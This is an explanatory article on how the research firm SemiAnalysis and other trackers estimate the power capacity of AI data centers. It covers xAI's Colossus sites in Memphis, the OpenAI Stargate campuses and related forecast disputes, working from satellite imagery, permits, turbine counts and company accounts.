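# How SemiAnalysis tracks the data centers of xAI, OpenAI and Meta

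## How SemiAnalysis turns a building site into a megawatt figure

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells estimates of how much computing capacity each AI company is building, where, and by when. Dylan Patel started it alone in 2020 and is still its chief executive and chief analyst, according to his biography on the firm's site, SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel*. Many readers know the firm from its newsletter on chips and data centers, but the data center figures come from a separate product, the Datacenter Industry Model, a database of past, present and forecast capacity from 2017 to 2032. The current product page, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, gives its coverage as more than 6,000 sites, up from 5,000 in an earlier version.

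Buyers get an Excel workbook, quarterly updates and calls with the analysts. Cloud companies use it to watch each other. Chip and equipment vendors want to know where their products will be installed and which sites will be delayed, and investors use this information to trade. SemiAnalysis' *Careers* page also lists hedge funds and government agencies as clients.

The database includes three of the most closely watched buildouts in the United States. Elon Musk's xAI runs the Colossus data centers around Memphis. Oracle and its partners are building the Stargate sites for OpenAI, beginning with Abilene, Texas. Meta is building data centers in tents, along with two very large clusters, Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana.

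### Why megawatts

Power supply is a better measure of an AI data center than floor area or chip count. Electricity is what developers struggle to get, and an analyst who knows a site's power supply can estimate how many chips of a given type it can run. Floor area is less useful because space is cheap. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, attributed roughly 90% of the cost of rented data center capacity to power and 10% to physical space. Chip counts are hard to compare because each generation of chips differs in speed and power use.

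SemiAnalysis measures data centers by critical IT power, the electricity available to the computers and networking equipment in the racks. Patel and colleagues worked through an example with Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time. The chip is rated at 700 watts, but the total is 1,389 watts when its share of the surrounding processors, memory, storage and networking is included. A cluster of 20,480 chips therefore needs 28.4 megawatts (MW) of IT power.

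Gross power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of gross to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. With the example's PUE of 1.25, the cluster would need about 35.6 MW at full load. Computers rarely run at full load, though, and at 80% utilization the average draw from the grid is 28 or 29 MW. This is almost exactly the IT figure by coincidence, which makes the two easy to confuse.

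Epoch AI, a research group, counts a total of 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of gross power at the 96 sites in *Data Centers*, its free database of AI data centers. At that ratio, a "one-gigawatt" campus has 1,000 MW for its computers if the figure refers to IT power, but only about 770 MW if it refers to gross power.

### From bare land to live load

SemiAnalysis moves every site in the model through five stages and reads different evidence at each.

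**Land and permits.** Analysts search property records, zoning changes and permit applications, often before any public announcement. Air-quality permits are especially useful because a developer has to list the generators or turbines it wants to run. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the applications can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. No filing guarantees construction, because plans change. Some local governments also put nothing online, and it can take more than four years after a land purchase for a data center to start operating.

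Software detects when a site breaks ground by comparing successive satellite images and flagging grading, foundations and steel. The analysts then apply typical construction times to that start date. The start date is weak evidence of a finish date. Microsoft, for example, broke ground on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin and then paused work in January 2025, as Epoch AI notes. Ed Zitron, a prominent skeptic of the AI boom, makes the fair point in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At that "under construction" covers everything from a pile of scaffolding to a nearly complete building.

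**Shell and fit-out.** At this stage, an analyst can start to estimate capacity from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so engineers size the cooling plant to match the load. An analyst can count the chillers (large cooling machines on the roof or beside the building), estimate how much heat each can remove, and work out the building's planned capacity. SemiAnalysis used this method at xAI's Colossus 2. Backup generators can provide a second estimate, but some sites, such as Meta's Prometheus, have none. The chiller method also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Even where chillers can be counted, some may not be connected yet.

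An analyst can now judge whether the site is **energized**, meaning that electricity has reached it, from substations, transformers, utility filings and power data obtained through public-records requests. A place in the queue for a grid connection is much weaker evidence. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Utilities also miss their own dates. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that agree to supply, say, 500 MW in 2027 and later change the date to 2029.

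In the **live load** stage, chips arrive and the computers run. Satellite images don't show the racks under a roof, so SemiAnalysis checks its site totals against its estimates of chip shipments and of the power each chip draws. Outsiders have the least evidence at this stage. The firm offers clients a building-by-building split of OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts between training and everyday use. Property records, permits and images would not reveal that split, and Epoch AI warns that the arrangement between a cloud company and its AI tenant at any one site is often secret. The split must therefore rest on modeling, private information, or both.

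SemiAnalysis needs automation to cover thousands of sites. An older description of the product, also titled SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, mentions a neural network being trained to read satellite images. By June 2026 the firm had a "Vision Model" trained on hundreds of thousands of these images, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). AI agents monitor thousands of municipal, county, state and utility websites, some of which still publish scanned pages and handwritten exhibits. The firm also scrapes the social media pages of construction companies and local opposition groups, visits sites, and asks regulators for documents that have never been digitized.

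The firm can also order a satellite image of a particular site on a particular day. That matters when a company has promised delivery by a certain date and the imagery vendors' normal schedule would miss that date.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, which rents out AI computing, is the tenant of a planned 300 MW campus in Vineland, New Jersey. In March 2025 the site's developer, DataOne, set targets of 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States. It planned to save time with precast and prefabricated parts, and the shell went up very fast.

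The mechanical and electrical work lagged. In September a DataOne executive said the first 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but satellite images showed only the first batch of chillers being installed on the roof, enough for 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that this first half was delivered around October. An image from December 15 showed the second batch still being installed, so they concluded that roughly 25 MW was running, compared with the 100 MW promised for year-end. They estimate that the full 50 MW would be complete in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after the announcement, which they consider very fast by industry standards.

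The missing chillers set only an upper limit on how much power the site could use. They rule out 50 MW, let alone 100, but the computers may have been drawing less than 25. That limit was enough to show that the company would miss its target. The company's promises were public at the time, and SemiAnalysis has since published the December image. Only SemiAnalysis and its paying clients know when those clients first heard about the delay.

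An analyst looking only at the rooftop chillers would also miss the site's next problem. Michael Thomas, the chief executive of the data center tracker Cleanview, reports that Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant there. He writes in *Bypassing the Grid* that Microsoft has agreed to take the computing capacity in nine installments, seven of which depend on that plant.

### Was half of 2026 late?

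The Nebius timeline appeared during a dispute over data center delays. In February 2026 the market intelligence company Sightline Climate forecast that 30–50% of the large data center capacity due worldwide that year would not arrive on time. Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 GW due, with about 5 GW under construction and the other 11 GW only announced. On April 1 a Bloomberg article about shortages of electrical equipment cited the company's US figures of 12 GW due in 2026, with about a third under construction. Other outlets made stronger claims in headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*.

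SemiAnalysis responded in June. Knuhtsen and colleagues described Sightline's position as 12 GW due in the US and 5 GW under construction. They said the second figure was several times too low, because the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, excluding the data centers they lease.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis were probably counting different things. Sightline's 5 GW is its February figure for the whole world, though Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* places most of it in the United States. It covers only sites due in 2026. SemiAnalysis gave no completion year for its 5 GW, and a building under construction in June 2026 could easily be due in 2027 or later. Sightline has counted those later sites too. Its US figures, as reported by Wilkins in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, include 6.3 GW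 under construction for 2027 and another 4.5 GW with no firm date. With the roughly 4 GW due in 2026, Sightline's total is nearly 15 GW, easily large enough to include two companies with more than 5 GW between them.

So the comparison doesn't refute Sightline, but SemiAnalysis may still be right that Sightline misses a lot. Sightline tracks projects above 50 MW announced since 2024, which leaves out older, smaller and unannounced projects. A week after the rebuttal, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast 21 GW of US additions in 2026. They gave that number in a discussion of gross power. If it is gross, a PUE of 1.3 would make it about 16 GW of IT power, still well above Sightline's 12 GW. The real estate firm CBRE found a record 7.5 GW under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, but that count doesn't isolate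 sites due in 2026 either.

Microsoft claimed to have added about a gigawatt in each of two consecutive quarters. Zitron searched announcements and local news, found a few hundred megawatts, and concluded that the claim was false. But the same gap would appear if Microsoft leases or builds a lot of capacity without publicity, because a list of announcements would miss it.

SemiAnalysis's other objection is stronger. Most of the capacity that Sightline flagged was at the announcement stage, and a careful forecaster would never have expected it in 2026. The developer Cloudburst, for instance, announced a 1.2 GW campus in Texas with 50 MW to open in 2026, and some public estimates put down all 1.2 GW for that year. Knuhtsen and colleagues start to take a project seriously once it has at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

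- control of the land, through a purchase, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement
- a defined source of power, from the grid or from generators on site
- approved permits for construction and, where needed, for the generators' emissions

Deposits on equipment with long delivery times count as further evidence. The rule filters out speculative projects but can't be used to predict when a data center will be ready. SemiAnalysis moved Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI to 2029 because of permits and a gas pipeline, even though the project had a large tenant and ample funding.

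The two firms disagree less than their tone suggests. Sightline's analyst Olivia Wang told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers, and the company had recorded only nine cancellations. The phrase "half canceled" came from headline writers. Wang also expected 2026 to beat the previous year's record for new capacity, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Half of the capacity developers announced can be delayed without changing a forecast that never included it. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives an estimate close to Sightline's, with only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years arriving on time, but that share also depends on whose schedule the analyst believes.

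Sightline does not appear to have replied in public. SemiAnalysis also dismissed the estimates behind the headlines as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model assembled them from press releases. It offered no evidence that Sightline works this way.

### What an outsider can check

SemiAnalysis's best argument for its accuracy is that its forecast hardly changed over the six months to June 2026. Its year-end estimate for data centers that the big North American cloud companies build themselves moved by about 1%, and its estimate for rented capacity by less than 5%. That stability is consistent with a very good forecast, but also with late and early sites canceling out in the total, or with analysts being slow to accept bad news. The test is how many megawatts are running at the end of 2026, and the site-by-site numbers needed to grade the forecast are behind the paywall.

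The firm also credits itself with predicting that CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips, would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. Its evidence is that CoreWeave later gave the same number as guidance, which shows only that the firm predicted what CoreWeave would promise. An earlier copy of the product page, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, advertised a quarterly score comparing the megawatts each operator promised with those it delivered, but the current copy doesn't include that section. The score would measure how well operators kept their promises, while a skeptical buyer would want to compare SemiAnalysis's own past forecasts with what was built.

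The methods are only partly open. The product page attributes the tracking to publicly available evidence, while Knuhtsen and colleagues list the ways they go beyond it and add that "the full stack is not disclosed publicly." They also have an obvious interest in the outcome of the argument. Their article repeatedly credits the firm with being first to identify a delay and then directs readers to the product. A profile of Patel in The Information describes the founder as working across the "blurred lines between media, tech and investing." SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* requires approval for every staff trade and restricts trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, but these rules don't make the forecasts easier to audit.

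Public trackers help more. Epoch AI gives its data away and publishes its formulas. For a site with visible cooling equipment it calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A statistical model estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number and width of its fans. The model was fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The overhead term allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Gross power is IT power multiplied by a peak PUE, which defaults to 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

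At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. In Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an implausible 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building. Where Epoch has another figure for comparison, its estimates are between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it tuned the model on the same reference data, so this range makes the model look more accurate than it is. More cautiously, Epoch says four in five estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Its estimates aren't entirely independent of SemiAnalysis, since one source for its PUE assumptions is a SemiAnalysis article.

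Cleanview works mainly from documents. For its study of behind-the-meter power, meaning electricity that data centers generate for themselves, Thomas went through hundreds of permits, securities filings and utility filings to find out which turbines and engines developers were installing, then checked construction on Airbus satellite images. He found about 2 GW of generation operating in mid-2026 and expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis's forecast is somewhat higher, because it expects about 3 GW of IT power, which needs closer to 4 GW of generation.

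## Counting chillers and turbines from above: xAI's Colossus sites

xAI put its first large data center, Colossus 1, inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, described a site of about 300 MW with roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and about 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. They wrote that xAI had erected it in 122 days.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, said in its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that the first 100,000 H100s, about 130 MW, took 122 days to bring online. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar timeline, with a new road visible on April 24, 2024, and 139 MW of IT power by September 2. The site didn't reach 200,000 chips until February 2025. In August 2026, however, SemiAnalysis credited xAI with 300 MW in 122 days, more than twice the figure in the *S-1/A*.

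### From 119 chillers to 110,000 chips

SemiAnalysis dates the start of Colossus 2 to March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a Memphis warehouse of a million square feet and two neighboring plots. In an image from August 22, Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers. They read these as roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. They didn't publish the steps in between, but simple division recovers them:

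200 MW ÷ 119 chillers ≈ 1.7 MW per chiller

200 MW ÷ 110,000 chips ≈ 1.8 kW per chip

Only the count of 119 chillers comes from the image. The 1.7 MW per chiller is an assumption about which model xAI bought and how much heat it can remove in a Memphis summer. An analyst also has to decide whether any of the chillers are spares. The 1.8 kW per chip covers the chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, which comes to about 131 kW for a rack of 72. At 1.4 MW per chiller, the same count would give about 93,000 chips, and at 2 MW about 132,000.

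The estimate held up well for one based on counting chillers in a photograph. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also put them at about 200 MW (*Colossus 2*, 2026). Nine months later SpaceX described the first cluster as about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power". SpaceX's glossary doesn't define that term, but Epoch takes it to mean the servers that hold the chips, and estimates 239 MW for all the IT equipment. SemiAnalysis's estimate was 5% below the 210 MW figure and 16% below the 239 MW one.

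The match on the number of chips is less impressive than it looks, because SemiAnalysis may have known roughly how many were coming before it counted anything. It wrote in the same report that xAI already had its allocation from Nvidia.

The chillers also didn't show that any chips were running. Musk had posted a picture of some racks in July, but on September 8 the turbines that would power them were still not fully connected. Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to around October 19, when the turbines looked connected and the battery building looked complete. That was about two months after SemiAnalysis counted the chillers. SemiAnalysis does warn, in a note on its chart, of a lag between when a data center is operational and when its GPUs are.

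### Six months against fifteen

Ontiveros and colleagues claimed that xAI had done in six months at Colossus 2 what took Oracle, the developer Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at the first Stargate site in Abilene.

The six months run from the purchase of the warehouse to the August image, when cooling equipment was on the ground. xAI took about seven and a half months to get from the purchase to Epoch's date for the first working cluster. SpaceX claims only 91 days for the same cluster, but it can't be counting from the purchase on March 7, because 91 days later is early June, before the first racks appeared. SemiAnalysis doesn't give the dates behind Abilene's 15 months, so readers can't check whether that period ends at the same event as xAI's six months.

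A bigger problem is that xAI started with a finished building, while Abilene's developers started with land. The industry benchmark SpaceX compares itself with, about two years for a 100 MW data center, is also for a new site. Even at seven and a half months, xAI was roughly twice as fast as the Abilene team, but some of that speed came from buying a warehouse and some from not waiting for the grid. The Colossus timeline is therefore weaker evidence of how fast xAI can build on empty land, which matters a great deal for SemiAnalysis's later forecasts.

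### Power from across the state line

In the August image, SemiAnalysis found no turbines and no substation beside the building. The Greater Memphis Chamber had said in May that xAI would not put turbines in Memphis. The analysts found the power supply about a kilometer away, in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power plant in mid-2025. Images showed seven 35 MW turbines there, Tesla batteries, and new power lines running to the data center.

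Seven such turbines can generate 245 MW. With 200 MW of computers, that leaves a plausible 45 MW for cooling and losses, so the two estimates support each other, but there is no spare capacity if a turbine breaks down. Ontiveros and colleagues described all seven as operating in mid-September. Epoch's image from a week earlier showed them only partly connected, though a still photograph is poor evidence of whether a turbine is running.

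Aerial images can't show turbines that haven't arrived, so SemiAnalysis turned to the accounts of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out gas turbines and has to publish its order book because it is listed in New York. Orders from xAI made up 67% of Solaris's 1,700 MW total, or 1,140 MW. About 240 MW of that was at Colossus 1, and the other 900 MW was going to a joint venture in which Solaris holds 50.1% and xAI 49.9%. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. It had about 425 MW more without a customer, and SemiAnalysis predicted that xAI would take that too, for a total above 1.5 GW of gross power.

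xAI got there about a year before Solaris's date. In mid-May 2026 the tracker behind Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted 59 turbines at Southaven, with about 1.3 GW of capacity, and another 198 MW at Colossus 1. Solaris's accounts were a good guide to what Solaris would deliver, but xAI had other suppliers. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines outright.

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) explains that renting made this speed possible. A new industrial turbine takes 12 to 36 months to arrive. xAI instead rented 16 MW units that arrive by truck and can be running within weeks, and at Colossus 1 it also used 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid. Power from such machines often costs much more than grid power. But the paper estimates that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion per gigawatt each year, so opening a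 400 MW site six months early adds about $2 billion in revenue.

SemiAnalysis now tracks onsite gas power building by building, and has found 12 suppliers that each have more than 400 MW of orders for US data centers. It says it told subscribers about xAI's order for 1.9 GW of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan several weeks before writing about it publicly. Musk has confirmed the order on X, but an outsider can't check who heard about it first.

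### Turbines without a permit

Analysts had no air permit application to consult for the turbines running at Southaven. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

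As a result, even people with a strong interest in the number of turbines got it wrong. When the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, the groups behind the suit believed the plant had 33, according to Cleanview. The regulator then confirmed 46, and a few weeks later Cleanview counted 59 from above.

The only permit that existed was misleading. In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent generators with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW. An analyst who took the permit as a description of the plant would have come close to the right capacity that spring, but only by coincidence, because as of mid-May xAI had not installed any of the 41 generators.

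The NAACP alleges that xAI broke the Clean Air Act by installing 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025. It estimates that they could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It is asking the court to halt the turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) puts the figure at more than 5,000 tons for the plant as it stood in October. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and both figures are for potential emissions, not measured pollution. Neighbors have filed a separate suit over noise.

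xAI replies that it relied on the regulator's exemption. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf and that only the executive branch can enforce federal law, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). When the NAACP asked in May for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security, as DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reported.

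On October 19 the federal district court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request, holding that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the regulator's view didn't bind the court. Stan notes that the judge accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but it has rejected xAI's main argument that it didn't have to apply for permits.

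This matters for capacity estimates because Colossus 2 had no grid power as of May 2026. If a court ordered the turbines off, most of the computers would lose power, but satellite images would still show every chiller. The dispute has also produced thermal drone footage by the news organization Floodlight, which shows the heat of turbines that were running at the time, something ordinary satellite images don't show. Earthjustice displays the footage on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

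### Musk's gigawatt

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI published a satellite image and estimated that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have responded directly to the estimate.

The power supply is even stronger evidence against the claim. SemiAnalysis's images from February show 27 turbines at Southaven with a capacity of about 495 MW. Batteries can smooth the supply but can't add to it for long, so without a grid connection Colossus 2 could not have sustained 1 GW, however many chips xAI had installed. In June, SpaceX claimed only about 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and 2 together. Musk may have been describing the finished project, since the 550,000 chips xAI had advertised for the site would need about 1 GW at 1.8 kW each.

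Epoch AI was also too optimistic. When it announced its free database in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of gross power in February 2026. Its later figures for that period are much lower. The table shows them alongside the turbine counts.

| 2026 | IT power at Colossus 2, Epoch AI | Turbines at Southaven | Generating capacity | Who counted the turbines |
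|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 239 MW | 27 | about 495 MW | SemiAnalysis |
| April–May | 490 MW | 59 | about 1.3 GW | Cleanview |
| June–July | 946 MW | 69 | over 1.2 GW | SemiAnalysis |

Cleanview's 59 turbines have at least as much capacity as SemiAnalysis's 69, averaging about 22 MW each, while SemiAnalysis's probably average closer to 18. The two firms may well agree on the number of machines but disagree on the models. Generating capacity is also well above IT power throughout, because a plant with no grid connection needs spare turbines as well as power for cooling.

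Epoch's 946 MW figure depends partly on SpaceX's numbers. SpaceX's prospectus lists clusters of 210 and 220 MW at Colossus 2 and an expansion of more than 400 MW, for running totals of 210, 430 and 830 MW. Epoch's IT figures are each about 1.14 times those totals. Epoch uses the images to check whether xAI had built enough to support SpaceX's numbers, and for June it found cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and generation for about 900 MW. Those figures are better for an estimate that doesn't start from SpaceX's claims. Even at 850 MW, cooling and losses would bring the site's gross power to about a gigawatt, so Musk's claim probably came true around June, five months after the announcement.

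### MiniHard and the 10 GW forecast

SemiAnalysis published its next public update, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), on August 7, days after SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company. The update includes two pairs of satellite images. One pair shows Southaven growing from 27 turbines in February to 69 in July. The other shows a new building called MiniHard, which had begun to rise in March and was well advanced by July.

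SemiAnalysis projected that MiniHard would reach 450–500 MW about five months after the structure started going up, which would mean August. It also projected that SpaceX's total would reach 2 GW by the end of 2026 and about 10 GW by the end of 2027.

MiniHard is an important test because, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, it is xAI's first large data center on empty land. If it reached 450 MW in five months, the old objection about ready-made warehouses would be much weaker. Epoch expects it to take longer. Its June image shows a half-finished roof on a third building at Colossus 2, almost certainly MiniHard. Epoch estimates that the building will be completed in late February 2027, which would raise the site's IT power to 1,531 MW.

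The forecast for the end of 2026 depends largely on that disagreement. SpaceX had 1.4 GW in August, according to its quarterly report, as cited in The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. With a full MiniHard it would have about 1.9 GW, close to SemiAnalysis's number. On Epoch's schedule, the two Colossus sites would end the year at about 1.3 GW and reach 1.9 GW only in 2027. SpaceX's results in October don't resolve the disagreement. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, partly from leasing out computing power (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), but prices vary too much between contracts for revenue to be a good guide to megawatts.

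The 10 GW forecast is much bolder and not very independent of the company. On the earnings call, Musk had promised more than 2 GW by the end of 2026 and a total closer to 10 GW than 5 GW by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis arrived at nearly the same numbers. Its own evidence, which only subscribers can see, is a list of sites that would suit SpaceX and a quarter-by-quarter list of the generating equipment available from more than 30 suppliers. In the public text, SemiAnalysis bases its argument mostly on xAI's past speed.

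At its past pace, SpaceX would fall far short of 10 GW. Going from 2 to 10 GW in a year means adding about 670 MW a month. Southaven added about 140 MW of generation a month during the five months that impressed SemiAnalysis, and some of that went to cooling and spares. SpaceX would have to build the equivalent of 16 to 18 MiniHards in 12 months, which it could do only by working on many sites at once. Ontiveros and colleagues concede that this will be "a different story", with SpaceX searching the whole country for land that has gas and easy permitting.

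Money is the other constraint. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the expansion would cost $300–500 billion in 2027. SpaceX's AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, so its rate of spending would have to rise roughly tenfold or more. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help with financing and customers to pay very high prices for computing they can get within three to five months. It considers a 3 GW contract with Microsoft realistic, partly because Microsoft could cancel on 90 days' notice, as Anthropic can under its existing deal. That right is attractive for Microsoft but gives lenders a reason to hesitate before financing several hundred billion dollars of equipment.

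Permits could be harder to get than money. xAI's speed at Southaven depended on a regulator that let it run dozens of turbines without permits, and Judge Brown has now rejected the "mobile" exemption behind that decision. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but it rests on federal rules that Mississippi adopted, so SpaceX would take a considerable risk by planning 8 GW around the same exemption elsewhere.

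## Leases, permits and pipeline filings: the Stargate sites

The name Stargate covers a company, a building site and a brand. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced a joint venture called Stargate that would spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. People also use the name for the campus in Abilene, Texas, which was already under construction. Crusoe builds the data centers there, Oracle leases them and owns the chips inside, and OpenAI uses the chips. OpenAI has since given the name to six more US sites.

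The table follows the April 2026 list in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Capacities are gross power.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | 1.2 GW |
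| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW |

Epoch had to convert some of these figures because developers don't all report the same measure. Vantage, for example, gives 1.4 GW of IT power for Shackelford County. Epoch converts this to about 2 GW to account for the site's closed-loop cooling, which will need a lot of electricity in a Texas summer.

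Satellite images are only part of the evidence for the Stargate sites. Oracle has landlords and, as a listed company, publishes accounts. Several of the sites also depend on new gas plants, which need permits.

### Who found Abilene

Days after the announcement, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* that SemiAnalysis had discussed the Abilene site "publicly" four months earlier, referring to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). The free part of that September 2024 article says that Microsoft and OpenAI were building campuses close to a gigawatt and working with Oracle, Crusoe and others, which confirms that SemiAnalysis had the right partners by then. The free part doesn't mention Abilene, and the section on OpenAI's plans is behind the paywall, so only subscribers can check whether SemiAnalysis had also identified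 the town.

The site was already publicly known by then, but connecting it to OpenAI was harder. Crusoe had applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant there about five months before the Stargate announcement and got it in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

In early 2025 the forecaster Vladimir Nesov tried to work out how many chips Abilene's first buildings could hold. A SemiAnalysis aerial photo showed two buildings with four sections each. Crusoe had said that each building would hold 100,000 GPUs, and had also mentioned 200 MW without making clear what that figure covered. Nesov allowed 2 kW for each chip and its share of the other equipment:

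100,000 chips × 2 kW = 200 MW

Because of the match, Nesov took 200 MW to be the power of one building and estimated that the pair held 200,000 chips. That was double the number Crusoe later disclosed, which was 50,000 per building. Epoch AI puts each building at 103 MW, so the 200 MW almost certainly covered both. Nesov had the right number of buildings and almost exactly the right power per chip. The error came from Crusoe's earlier claim about chips, which the arithmetic seemed to confirm.

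### 880 MW from leases and accounts

SemiAnalysis published a better estimate of Oracle's leases at Abilene in June 2025. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimated that Oracle leased about 220 MW of IT capacity there in mid-2024 and about 660 MW more in early 2025, for a total of 880 MW.

They then looked for the same deals in Oracle's accounts. When a company signs a long contract, it adds the promised revenue to its contracted backlog, or remaining performance obligations (RPO). Oracle's leasing and backlog both grew in the quarter that included January 2025, so the analysts concluded that Oracle had booked the second phase with OpenAI in that quarter. They placed the first phase two quarters earlier.

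This is good evidence about timing because the two figures come from opposite sides of the deal, with the leases showing what Oracle owes its landlords and the backlog showing what customers owe Oracle. It is weaker evidence about who the customer was, because Oracle reports one backlog for the whole company and the same article says ByteDance, TikTok's parent, was Oracle's largest GPU customer.

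The megawatt figures also can't be derived from the backlog. They seem to come from counting buildings, since 220 and 660 MW are exactly two and six buildings at 110 MW each. The article's value for the leases, $15–20 billion over 15 years, isn't an independent check either, because it may be the megawatts multiplied by a standard rent. Elsewhere the article puts the rent on 2 GW at about $3 billion a year, or $1.5 million per megawatt, and at that rate 880 MW would cost $19.8 billion over 15 years.

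Still, SemiAnalysis's estimate was only 7% too high. Fifteen months later, on September 10, 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 75% of the total. That implies 824 MW for the whole campus, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The often-quoted 1.2 GW is the gross power of the same eight buildings.

The article also shows how much risk Oracle took. Oracle had committed to pay rent for 15 years to a developer that had never built anything this large, while OpenAI's contracts ran for only five. Those contracts were for close to $10 billion a year, and OpenAI's annualized revenue in mid-2024 was about $2 billion.

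SemiAnalysis has since reversed the method and now forecasts backlog from what it sees at building sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues credit it with predicting about $35 billion of newly signed contracts by the first quarter of 2026, apparently at CoreWeave. The forecast isn't public.

### A joint venture that "doesn't really exist"

In mid-2025 Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Oracle had not yet signed any Stargate contracts. Many investors took this to mean that $500 billion of new business was still to come, but Ontiveros and colleagues disagreed. As far as they knew, the Stargate joint venture "doesn't really exist" and had done nothing meaningful, while the Abilene deal with OpenAI was real and already in Oracle's books. They expected more gigawatt-scale deals from OpenAI itself, but thought a contract with the joint venture would only replace demand from OpenAI.

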